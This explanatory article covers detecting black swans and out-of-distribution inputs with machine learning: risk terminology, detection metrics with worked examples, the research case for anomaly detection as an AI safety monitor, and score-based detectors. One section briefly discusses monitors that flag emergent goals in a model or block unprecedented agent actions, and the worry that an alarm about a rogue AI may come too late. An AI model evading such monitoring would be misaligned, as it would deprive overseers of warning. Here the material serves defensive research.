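# Detecting black swans and novel distribution shifts with machine learning

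## What a black swan is, and what it means for a model to detect one

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A model that sorts photographs, approves loans or steers a car has learned patterns from past cases, called its training data, and it works best on new cases that resemble them. Many of the most harmful events resemble nothing in anyone's data. Researchers who work on detecting such events study whether a model can at least recognize that a case is new, so that it can stop or hand the decision to a person. The field takes some of its terms from finance and economics and others from statistics, and the two sets do not fit together very well.

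### Black swans and grey swans

Europeans believed for centuries, from many sightings, that all swans were white, until travellers saw black ones in Australia. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb named a kind of event after these birds. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, he gives such events three attributes: they lie outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility; they have an extreme impact; and people invent explanations afterwards that make them look predictable. The impact can be good (Taleb counts the spread of the internet), but work on safety concerns harmful black swans.

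Taleb argues that no event is a black swan for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. This matters for machine learning because the observer is a model, which can lack knowledge that even a child has.

A grey swan is an extreme event that people know to be possible but that is absent, or nearly absent, from the record. In the book's *Glossary*, Taleb defines it as a black swan "that we can somewhat take into account", such as an earthquake or a stock market crash, although nobody can work out its properties precisely. Climate scientists use a stricter definition. In *Grey swan tropical cyclones*, Lin and Emanuel (2015) use the term for storms that history alone would not predict but that physical knowledge and historical data together may foresee. They simulated 7,800 storms that could have struck Tampa, Florida, in the climate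 of 1980–2005. The worst raised the sea there by 5.9 metres, compared with 4.0 metres in their simulation of the city's 1921 hurricane, and they estimated the yearly chance of such a surge at about 1 in 10,000. They also found a potentially large danger in the Persian Gulf, where no tropical cyclone has ever been recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created such a storm in a weather model by making small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until it followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), which turned west into the coast of the United States.

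Outside climate science, writers use the term "black swan" loosely. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, note that various writers have called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan and a grey swan, while Taleb called it a white one, an event of great impact that was certain to happen. They object to defining black swans by rarity, because calling something a once-in-a-century event requires a roughly correct model of what causes it, and on their account a black swan proves the model wrong. They reserve "black" for unknown unknowns, events that nobody had thought possible, and "grey" for known unknowns, events that people know can happen but cannot assign a probability to. Once a black swan has happened, people know that events of its kind are possible, so later ones are grey.

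The scheme is clear, but applying it is less straightforward. Barth and Schreft classify COVID-19 as a black swan, the 2003 SARS outbreak as grey and the 2009 H1N1 pandemic as white, which is odd if the test is whether anyone had thought of pandemics. They explain that people can contemplate an event and still badly misunderstand what it would mean. That is reasonable, but it makes the distinction between black and grey a matter of degree.

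### Risk and uncertainty

The colours rest on an older distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. For example, a company insuring ten thousand houses against fire can know roughly how many will burn. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is largely unique. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

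Lin and Emanuel's figure of 1 in 10,000 can be seen as an attempt to move a grey swan from Knight's category of uncertainty to his category of measurable risk, using simulated storms in place of the missing group of instances. The attempt succeeds only as far as the simulation can be trusted. Changing one assumption about storm size reduced the estimated return period of the 1921 surge from 100 to 300 years to as little as 60.

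*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean unknown unknowns, and warns that machine learning researchers usually mean something else by "uncertainty". A Bayesian method, for instance, spreads probability over a set of hypotheses that somebody has to define first. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) instead equates Knightian uncertainty with "epistemic uncertainty", the field's ordinary name for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Barth and Schreft count known unknowns as Knightian too. From here on, the term means what Knight meant by it, uncertainty that nobody can measure because no set of comparable cases exists.

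Some economists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues quote Milton Friedman, who thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. If Friedman is right, a novel event is just a very improbable one, and a good enough model of the world could estimate its probability. If Knight is right, some events will fall outside whatever the model assigns probabilities to, and an alarm triggered by low probability may never go off for them.

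### How inputs come to differ from the training data

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose someone trains a classifier on clear photographs of cats and dogs, and it can answer only "cat" or "dog". Its training distribution is clear photographs of cats and dogs, in roughly the proportions used in training. New photographs from that distribution are in-distribution, and photographs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs in use.

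If a user uploads a photograph of a dog in thick fog, it looks unlike the training pictures, but "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier can still give it. This is covariate shift. If the photograph shows an aeroplane instead, neither of the classifier's two answers is right. This is semantic shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the aeroplane example. The paper also distinguishes far OOD inputs, such as the aeroplane, from near OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes in some way. A fox would be a near OOD input.

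Let *X* be the input and *Y* its label, with a joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a widely used survey, describes covariate shift as a change in *P*(*X*) that leaves *P*(*Y*) the same. It describes semantic shift as a change in *P*(*Y*) that also changes *P*(*X*), since new kinds of things bring new kinds of images. The survey uses semantic shift to mean new classes, but the notation is slightly too broad, because *P*(*Y*) also changes if the share of dogs rises from half to nine tenths and no new kind of animal appears.

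What the model should do depends on the type of shift. It should still answer "dog" when the dog is in fog, but it should decline to classify an aeroplane. Most work on OOD detection therefore targets semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to research on generalisation, a division that *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) still follows. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, a model that classifies medical images may need to refuse any image that departs from its training distribution, even if the only change is a covariate shift.

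Nobody would call an aeroplane a black swan, but it is a new class for a classifier trained without aeroplanes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, applies the scheme of knowns and unknowns to the model rather than to people. A new class is a known unknown if the classifier's design allows for classes beyond those in its training set, for instance through a "none of these" answer. An unknown unknown is a gap for which the design makes no allowance. Such a gap differs from an event that no human being had conceived, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other, since researchers can only experiment with inputs that somebody already has.

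### Three tasks under one name

Most papers use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to mean flagging a single input, such as a photograph, that doesn't come from the same distribution as the training data. Anomaly detection is closely related, but Li and colleagues point out that an anomaly need not come from a new distribution. A photograph of a hairless cat, for example, may be a rare sample from the training distribution.

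Detecting that a whole stream of inputs has changed is a separate task. If users of the classifier used to send as many cats as dogs and now send nine dogs for every cat, each photograph is still ordinary, so a detector that checks them one at a time misses the change. Detecting it requires comparing many recent inputs with many earlier ones. Yang and colleagues concentrate on single points in their survey and leave out these collective anomalies, as well as inputs that are odd only in their context.

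Judging that a novelty is dangerous is a further step, because a novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data, not how harmful it is. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that falter at traffic lights being carried on a trailer or at a plastic bag blowing about, both of which are rare but not threatening. Novelty can even be welcome. Yang and colleagues note that research on "novelty detection" in the strict sense treats new items as something to learn from, whereas anomaly detection tends to look for errors and fraud. A real threat may also look ordinary at first. Barth and Schreft give the example of a seemingly routine virus that turns out to be the start of a pandemic.

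Most strange inputs, then, are harmless, but some disasters consist of familiar inputs, and missing those is worse than raising a false alarm. Barth and Schreft describe the contracts that insured American mortgage-backed securities in 2007. The firms that sold them assumed that house prices could not fall in many states at once. Lenders' records contained many examples of families falling behind on their payments and of slumps in a single local market, but the models left out the possibility of a great many happening together. A detector that scored one loan at a time could have worked perfectly without ever raising an alarm. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was not new even as a combination of events. Several studies had already anticipated what it would do to New Orleans, so Lin and Emanuel do not count it as a grey swan, and a novelty detector is the wrong tool for a disaster of that sort.

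### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector is a rule that gives each input, or a stream of inputs, a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here are ten invented inputs to the cat-or-dog classifier, ordered by score, with the threshold at 0.50.

| Input | Where it comes from | Novelty score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat on a sofa | in-distribution | 0.05 | correctly passed |
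| Labrador in a park | in-distribution | 0.10 | correctly passed |
| Fox in a garden | OOD | 0.20 | missed event |
| Black cat at a window | in-distribution | 0.25 | correctly passed |
| Terrier in a bath | in-distribution | 0.35 | correctly passed |
| Dog in thick fog | OOD | 0.45 | missed event |
| Hairless cat in a jumper | in-distribution | 0.60 | false alarm |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.70 | correct alarm |
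| Lorry | OOD | 0.80 | correct alarm |
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.95 | correct alarm |

The two missed events count the same, although the classifier may well label the foggy dog correctly and cannot label the fox correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches the foggy dog without adding false alarms. Lowering it to 0.15 also catches the fox but adds false alarms for the black cat and the terrier, so choosing between these thresholds means choosing between missing the fox and raising those false alarms.

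To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones at every possible threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes AUROC as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one. The table has five of each, so there are 25 pairs. The teapot, the lorry and the aeroplane each outscore all five familiar inputs, which makes 15 pairs. The foggy dog outscores four and the fox outscores two, so the OOD input scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

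The other common measure, FPR@95, is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but papers differ on which class is positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treat familiar inputs as positive. The threshold must then accept 95% of the familiar inputs, and a false positive is an OOD input that is also accepted. The table has only five familiar inputs, so reaching 95% means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. The fox and the foggy dog are accepted too, so FPR@95 is 2 in 5, or 40%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* treats OOD inputs as positive. The threshold must then flag all five OOD inputs, which puts it just below 0.20. It also flags three of the five familiar inputs, so FPR@95 is 60%.

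The same detector therefore scores 40% or 60% on the same ten inputs, depending on the definition, though its AUROC is the same under both. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for referring to one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

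A good AUROC does not guarantee that a detector is usable, because a deployed detector runs at a single threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, compared detectors on nine kinds of artificial anomaly, with anomalies as the positive class. For eight of them, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-positive rate. For the ninth, different detectors did best on the two measures. The benchmark also considers how quickly a detector raises the alarm, which neither measure captures. Neither measure reflects the base rate, the proportion of all inputs that contain the event sought, which in practice will be far lower than the one half in the table.

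### Detecting is not forecasting

A forecast is made before an event begins, while a detector responds to signs that one is already under way. Taleb observes that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, they would have set up an early warning system. Such a system can help without predicting the earthquake, because it detects a wave that already exists and the wave takes time to reach the shore. The lead time is the time between an alarm and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Without lead time, even a correct alarm comes too late. Lin and Emanuel's simulations are a form of forecasting. They can help planners in Tampa decide how high to build, but they do not detect a storm when it forms.

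By Taleb's definition, nothing in the past convincingly points to a black swan, so nobody can forecast one, and he advises making things robust to error instead of trying to predict better. The definition still leaves room for detecting a black swan in its first minutes or weeks. His tsunami example raises a difficulty, though, because people build tsunami sensors only after they have thought of tsunamis. The builders of a black swan detector would not have thought of the event beforehand, and researchers hope that knowing what normal inputs look like will be enough.

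## The case for detection as a safety capability of its own

Some researchers want the field to develop novelty detection as a safety measure in its own right, apart from improving model accuracy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety work into four problems: robustness (building systems that withstand hazards), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving models the right goals) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks). The paper places anomaly detection, its broad term for flagging unfamiliar inputs and behaviour, under monitoring.

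They wrote for ordinary machine learning researchers. In a comment in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks explained that they had mostly left existential risks (those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential) implicit to avoid alienating academics. He nevertheless considered anomaly detection "an indispensable tool" against these risks. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) openly made the case for anomaly detection as a way to reduce existential risk.

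### From a more connected world to an alarm

Hendrycks and colleagues expected future AI systems to operate in broader, larger and more connected settings, with more feedback loops, in which a system's output changes the inputs that it and others receive next. They argued that such settings lead to more extreme events. Designers cannot anticipate everything during training. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign that hangs on an open gate, appears on a shirt, or is held upside down by a traffic officer. In 2021, even models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in rare scenes. A system will therefore eventually meet something it cannot handle, and something has to warn the operators or trigger a fallback, such as stopping the system.

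The premises come from the paper's discussion of robustness, where they support a different conclusion, that systems must become unusually robust and adaptable. Someone could accept them all and still spend the whole research budget on making systems more robust. The case for detection needs a further premise, that no single safeguard is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the four problems to slices of Swiss cheese, which together stop more hazards than any slice does alone. Layering helps only if the safeguards miss different hazards. Detectors may not meet this condition, because a detector often learns from the same data as the model it guards and may share its blind spots.

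### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from risk analysis to show what each kind of safety work contributes:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and common a source of danger is, "exposure" means how much people or systems come into contact with it, and "vulnerability" means how easily it harms them. A chemical company can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, and the formula is not meant for numerical calculation.

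Detection reduces exposure to hazards. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a wet-floor sign keeps away people who heed it, even though it doesn't dry the floor or strengthen anyone's bones. This works only if people act on the warning and whoever put up the sign already knew about wet floors. A novelty detector warns only that something about the floor is unfamiliar, so the fallback has to be safe even when nobody knows what is wrong.

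Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This explains why Hendrycks and Mazeika value early warning so highly. But the extended formula is useless for ranking such risks, because they would all be infinite.

Reliability can be measured in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose a system handles 99% of cases safely, which is two nines. If a detector catches 90% of the failures in time, and the fallback does no harm, the system reaches 99.9%, or three nines. If the detector catches only half, the system reaches 99.5%, or about 2.3 nines.

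### Alarms that operators will still heed

Hendrycks and colleagues base their model of good practice on high-reliability organisations, which run complex and dangerous operations such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and are relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes. They suggest that such organisations may one day operate powerful AI systems and would rely on anomaly detectors for warnings. The detectors would need high recall, meaning they catch a large share of the real hazards, and few false alarms, because operators who hear too many start to ignore them. Achieving both requires a score that better separates hazards from harmless cases, since moving the threshold improves one at the expense of the other, as in the earlier example of the fox and the black cat. Operators would also want a likely explanation of each anomaly and help telling nuisances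 from hazards.

In 2021, detectors for large-scale images could not even reliably flag previously unseen random noise. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this to the representations, the internal descriptions that a model forms of its inputs, which tended to work poorly for unseen kinds of anomaly.

Researchers hope to use detection for much more than spotting odd photographs. An alarm for novel misuse could trigger a fail-safe and send the case to a person. Detectors could also catch emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or goals that appear in a model though nobody planned them, such as the ability to do arithmetic in larger versions of the language model GPT-3. Woodside and Hendrycks also suggest detectors that scan hospitals for new pathogens and detectors that block an AI agent from taking unprecedented actions. They hope to detect "black balls" as well, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's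 term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

This breadth is much of the appeal. Hendrycks and colleagues matched twelve research problems against five kinds of hazard (known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails and adversaries), and anomaly detection was the only one they credited with helping against all five. But the targets have little in common technically. A hospital scanner could compare genetic sequences with those of known organisms. It is much less clear what data a black-ball detector would use, and Woodside and Hendrycks do not specify any.

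### The Flash Crash of 2010

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, to show that computers can both create and succumb to rare events. They write that automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account of the two US regulators that investigated. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Traders who bought the falling futures and sold shares against them spread the selling pressure to the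 stock market. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

The futures exchange then used a fallback, which Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. The exchange's software pauses trading when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, would push the price beyond a preset range. It halted the E-mini for five seconds, during which traders could still place orders. The price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

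Individual shares had no such coordinated protection. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, orders moved to other venues, and at one point shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, because at that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by just under 10%. Duffy had an interest in crediting his own exchange's software, but the regulators also reported that prices stabilized when trading resumed. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke.

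The crash is good evidence for automatic fallbacks, because the last plunge before the pause took about half a second, too little time for anyone to respond to an alarm. It is weaker evidence for detectors that learn what is normal, because the rule that worked was fixed and its designers wrote it to guard against cascades of stop orders, a grey swan.

Kirilenko and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the trading systems overreacted. They examined E-mini transaction records from that day and the three days before. Among high-frequency traders, the most active intermediaries they studied, the relationship between changes in holdings and changes in price stayed the same during the crash. A monitor checking those traders for a departure from this pattern would have detected none. The pattern did change for a slower group of intermediaries.

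### Why the speed of change matters

Without retraining, a model becomes more outdated each month, at a rate that depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a model receives many equally common types of input, and each month a fixed share *r* of them, chosen at random, is replaced by types that have never occurred before. After *n* months, the share of types that are new to the model is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

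| Months since training | New types if 1% change each month | New types if 5% change each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% |

In the faster world, the operators would have to retrain about every ten weeks to keep the share of new types below 11%, the level it reaches in a year in the slower world.

A frozen detector also becomes outdated. If the system handles 10,000 inputs a day, a detector that flags every input of a new type and nothing else will raise about 1,100 alarms a day after a year in the slower world and about 4,600 in the faster one. No team could investigate that many, so rapid change makes a detector both more necessary and harder to use. Updating what the detector treats as familiar would reduce the alarms, but it could also cause the detector to accept a hazard that has become common.

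### Is more novelty more dangerous?

The table counts new types of input, most of which might be harmless. If the share of new inputs that are dangerous stays constant, moving from 11% to 46% roughly quadruples the number of dangerous ones. But that share falls if the faster change consists mostly of new slang and new phone models, and the number of dangerous inputs may then not grow at all.

*Position* (2025), which argues that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems, defines a black swan as a case where a plan that looks nearly optimal in the agent's own model of the world has a very different value in reality. By this definition, a new input doesn't create a black swan if the old plan still works. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that rare, high-risk events can also arise in unchanging environments, when people misjudge how likely an event is or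 how much harm it would do.

The link from more novelty to more danger therefore needs its own argument, and the argument from connectedness is thin. To support the claim that larger and more connected settings lead to more extreme events, Hendrycks and colleagues cite only a 2003 survey by Michael Mitzenmacher of the mathematical processes that generate power laws and a related family of distributions. Under a power law, the chance of an event larger than *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^−α. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, which still leaves far more very large events than a bell curve would. The survey can show how extreme events could arise, but we would need empirical evidence to know whether AI systems will face more of them as they become more connected, and one crash in 2010 is not enough.

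Hendrycks and colleagues' point about misuse is stronger, because it gives a reason for novelty and danger to go together. Familiar kinds of misuse are much easier to identify and block, so people with bad intentions have a reason to try something new, and the attempts that get through will tend to be novel. But the same people also have a reason to make a new tactic look ordinary, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected that they might use machine learning to do it.

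Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that designers have little incentive to prepare for events outside past experience. Unprecedented hazards will therefore tend to have fewer defences against them than equally severe familiar ones. This would make novel hazards more harmful on average, even if the proportion of novel events that are dangerous never changed.

### How its advocates rated the problem in 2022

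Detection needs its own line of research because better models do not automatically become better detectors. Woodside and Hendrycks judged in 2022 that general capability helped "somewhat", but that even a classifier with 100% accuracy would not come close to solving anomaly detection. Some methods that are popular for other reasons made detection worse, such as mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but that researchers could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. They saw this as an advantage because they wanted safety research that does not also make AI more powerful.

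These judgments rest largely on the image models of the time, and later evidence has weakened a similar one. The same 2022 list included the claim that general capability barely helps models resist inputs crafted to fool them. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability and found a high correlation for fixed sets of such inputs, but a relatively low one for attacks that adapt to the model. Woodside and Hendrycks themselves listed the objections that more intelligent models will find anomalies easy to detect and that an alarm about a rogue AI may come too late to stop it.

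In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues rated anomaly detection three out of three for importance, two for neglectedness and three for tractability. The tractability score meant that a large effort would be highly fruitful and that easy gains remained. A year later, Woodside and Hendrycks lowered tractability to two and called detecting image anomalies one of the hardest problems in image understanding. They kept importance at three because detection bears on many other problems, and neglectedness at two because many researchers already worked on it. Hendrycks was rating his own field, having helped develop outlier exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain on a collection of stand-in anomalies.

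### The case in 2025 and 2026

More recent versions of the argument rely less on a forecast that extreme events will become more common. *2COOOL* (2025), the outline of a workshop on driving hazards, points to a present weakness in self-driving systems, which recognize cars and pedestrians well under familiar conditions but can be "blind" to obstacles outside their training labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues from certification. Engineers verify a system at design time, but they may not know everything about the place where it will work, and their checks may not carry over to what it meets there. The system therefore has to detect novel inputs while it runs. This argument is easier to defend than the one from 2021 because it holds as long as the engineers' list of conditions is incomplete, even if extreme events never become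 more common.

*Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) proposes using AI agents, systems that can reason and use tools, to sort anomalies. On a ship, for example, an agent could combine sensor readings with environmental conditions to tell a harmless deviation from a failing propulsion system, and could run a simulation to test its guess. Such agents would separate nuisances from hazards, as Hendrycks and colleagues asked. They would also tie detection closely to general capability, and the advocates of 2022 had hoped to keep the two separate.

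Monitoring has become part of broader research plans. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international scientific meeting, covers monitoring individual AI systems and the whole AI ecosystem, as well as research on making society more resilient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the priorities to reflect the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse and incidents.

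Companies also need a way to respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they update their risk modelling when new risks are discovered after a model's release. The AI company G42 scored 25% on this. Its framework provides for regular reviews that may add new hazards to the list, but it has no mechanism for reassessing the risks the company already tracks when a new one is discovered.

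## Detectors that score one input at a time

OOD detectors compute their novelty scores from familiar data, and some also train on stand-in anomalies.

Most of the scores come from inside an ordinary classifier. An image classifier passes a picture through many layers of simple calculations. The last layer but one produces a long list of numbers, the feature vector, which summarizes the picture. The final layer turns the feature vector into one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

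*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the logit for class *i*. Methods that compute a score from these quantities without retraining the classifier are called post hoc.

### Softmax probability and energy

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats an input as more novel when this probability is lower. The idea is that a classifier tends to spread its probability over several classes when a picture fits none of them well, so the score suits inputs that fall between the known classes.

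The probability is badly misleading if taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC was lower when the new inputs resembled the training data. For a model trained to label the parts of speech in newspaper text, it was 0.80 for detecting text from Twitter and only 0.61 for text from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

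Softmax has another weakness, which is that it depends only on the differences between logits. If all the logits fall by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, called the energy:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*))

(The full formula also has a temperature parameter, which is 1 here.) Higher energy means the input is more novel. The sign is easy to get wrong because papers often report −*E*, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reverses the direction by mistake.

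Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier gains a third class, rabbit, and assigns a familiar picture of a cat the logits 9, 4 and 2 (all logits in this example are invented). The exponentials are about 8,103, 55 and 7, which add up to 8,165. The largest softmax probability is 8,103 / 8,165 = 0.992, and the energy is −log 8,165 = −9.01. An aeroplane gets logits 5, 0 and −2. Its exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 0.1, which add up to 149.5, so the largest probability is again 0.992, but the energy is −5.01. The table also includes a fox, which gets similar logits for cat and dog.

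| Input | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (familiar) | 9, 4, 2 | 0.992 | −9.01 |
| Aeroplane | 5, 0, −2 | 0.992 | −5.01 |
| Fox | 8.5, 8.3, 1 | 0.550 | −9.10 |

The energy score separates the aeroplane from the cat, which the softmax score cannot do. Softmax easily flags the fox, although the fox's energy makes it look slightly more familiar than the cat.

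Both patterns occur in real networks. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then showed it a photograph of a house number from the SVHN collection. The classifier's highest class probability was 0.99 for the house number and 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19. Across six collections other than CIFAR-10, scoring by energy instead of highest probability reduced the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for close-up photographs of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

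Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of familiar inputs, so energy tracks how common an input was in the training data. This is only partly convincing, because the usual training loss does not require familiar pictures to have lower energy, though they tend to in practice. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit for one picture changes its energy by 10 but leaves the loss the same.

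### Distance from the training data

A classifier can confidently label a picture "cat" even if the picture is far from everything in the training set, because the picture can still fall well on the cat side of the boundary between cats and dogs. Distance-based scores address this case by measuring how far the picture's feature vector is from those of familiar pictures.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. They computed the average feature vector *μ*ᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix *S*, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those averages. For a new picture with feature vector *z*, the novelty score is

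min over *i* of (*z* − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ᵢ)

which is the squared distance to the nearest class average. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 10. A picture that differs from the average cat by 5 on the first feature scores 25, since that is five times the normal variation. If it differs by 5 on the second feature instead, it scores only 0.25.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, this distance lowered FPR@95 to 45%, compared with 68% for softmax. Two additions together lowered it to 4%, and either one alone lowered it to below 9%, so the additions account for most of the gain over softmax. The first slightly changes each pixel of the new picture before computing the score, in the direction that makes the picture look more familiar. The second combines distances from several layers of the network, since earlier layers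 record details that the last ones may drop.

The method also allows a detector to be updated without retraining the network. Once people have identified a new kind of input, Lee and colleagues compute its average feature vector and adjust the covariance matrix. When new kinds of input appear often, this could spare operators some retraining.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud shaped like a bell curve, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Suppose the training dogs are all either greyhounds or pugs, and their features form two separate groups. The average of the dog features then lies in the empty space between the groups, and a strange animal whose features fall there will be scored as a typical dog.

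Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1 and stores those of the training pictures. The novelty score of a new picture is the distance from its scaled vector *z* to the *k*-th closest stored one:

*r*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

The strange animal between the greyhounds and the pugs would have no close neighbours, so it would score high. Using the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the first keeps one odd training picture from making every input near it look familiar.

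The detector has to store a library of training vectors and search it for every input, although modern software can search billions of pictures in milliseconds. As a compromise, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, sort the training pictures of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each internal measurement in each cluster. A new picture's score is the number of its measurements that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class.

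### Likelihood, and an early surprise

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves. Many types can compute a likelihood *p*(*x*), which is roughly how probable an input *x* is under the model. Pictures unlike the training data should have low likelihood. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested using such models to detect novelty, and many researchers considered them safer than classifiers, which can give wrong answers with high confidence.

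In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) unexpectedly found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of pictures than to the kind it was trained on. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely picture. CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training averaged 3.464, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore rated a typical house number as roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

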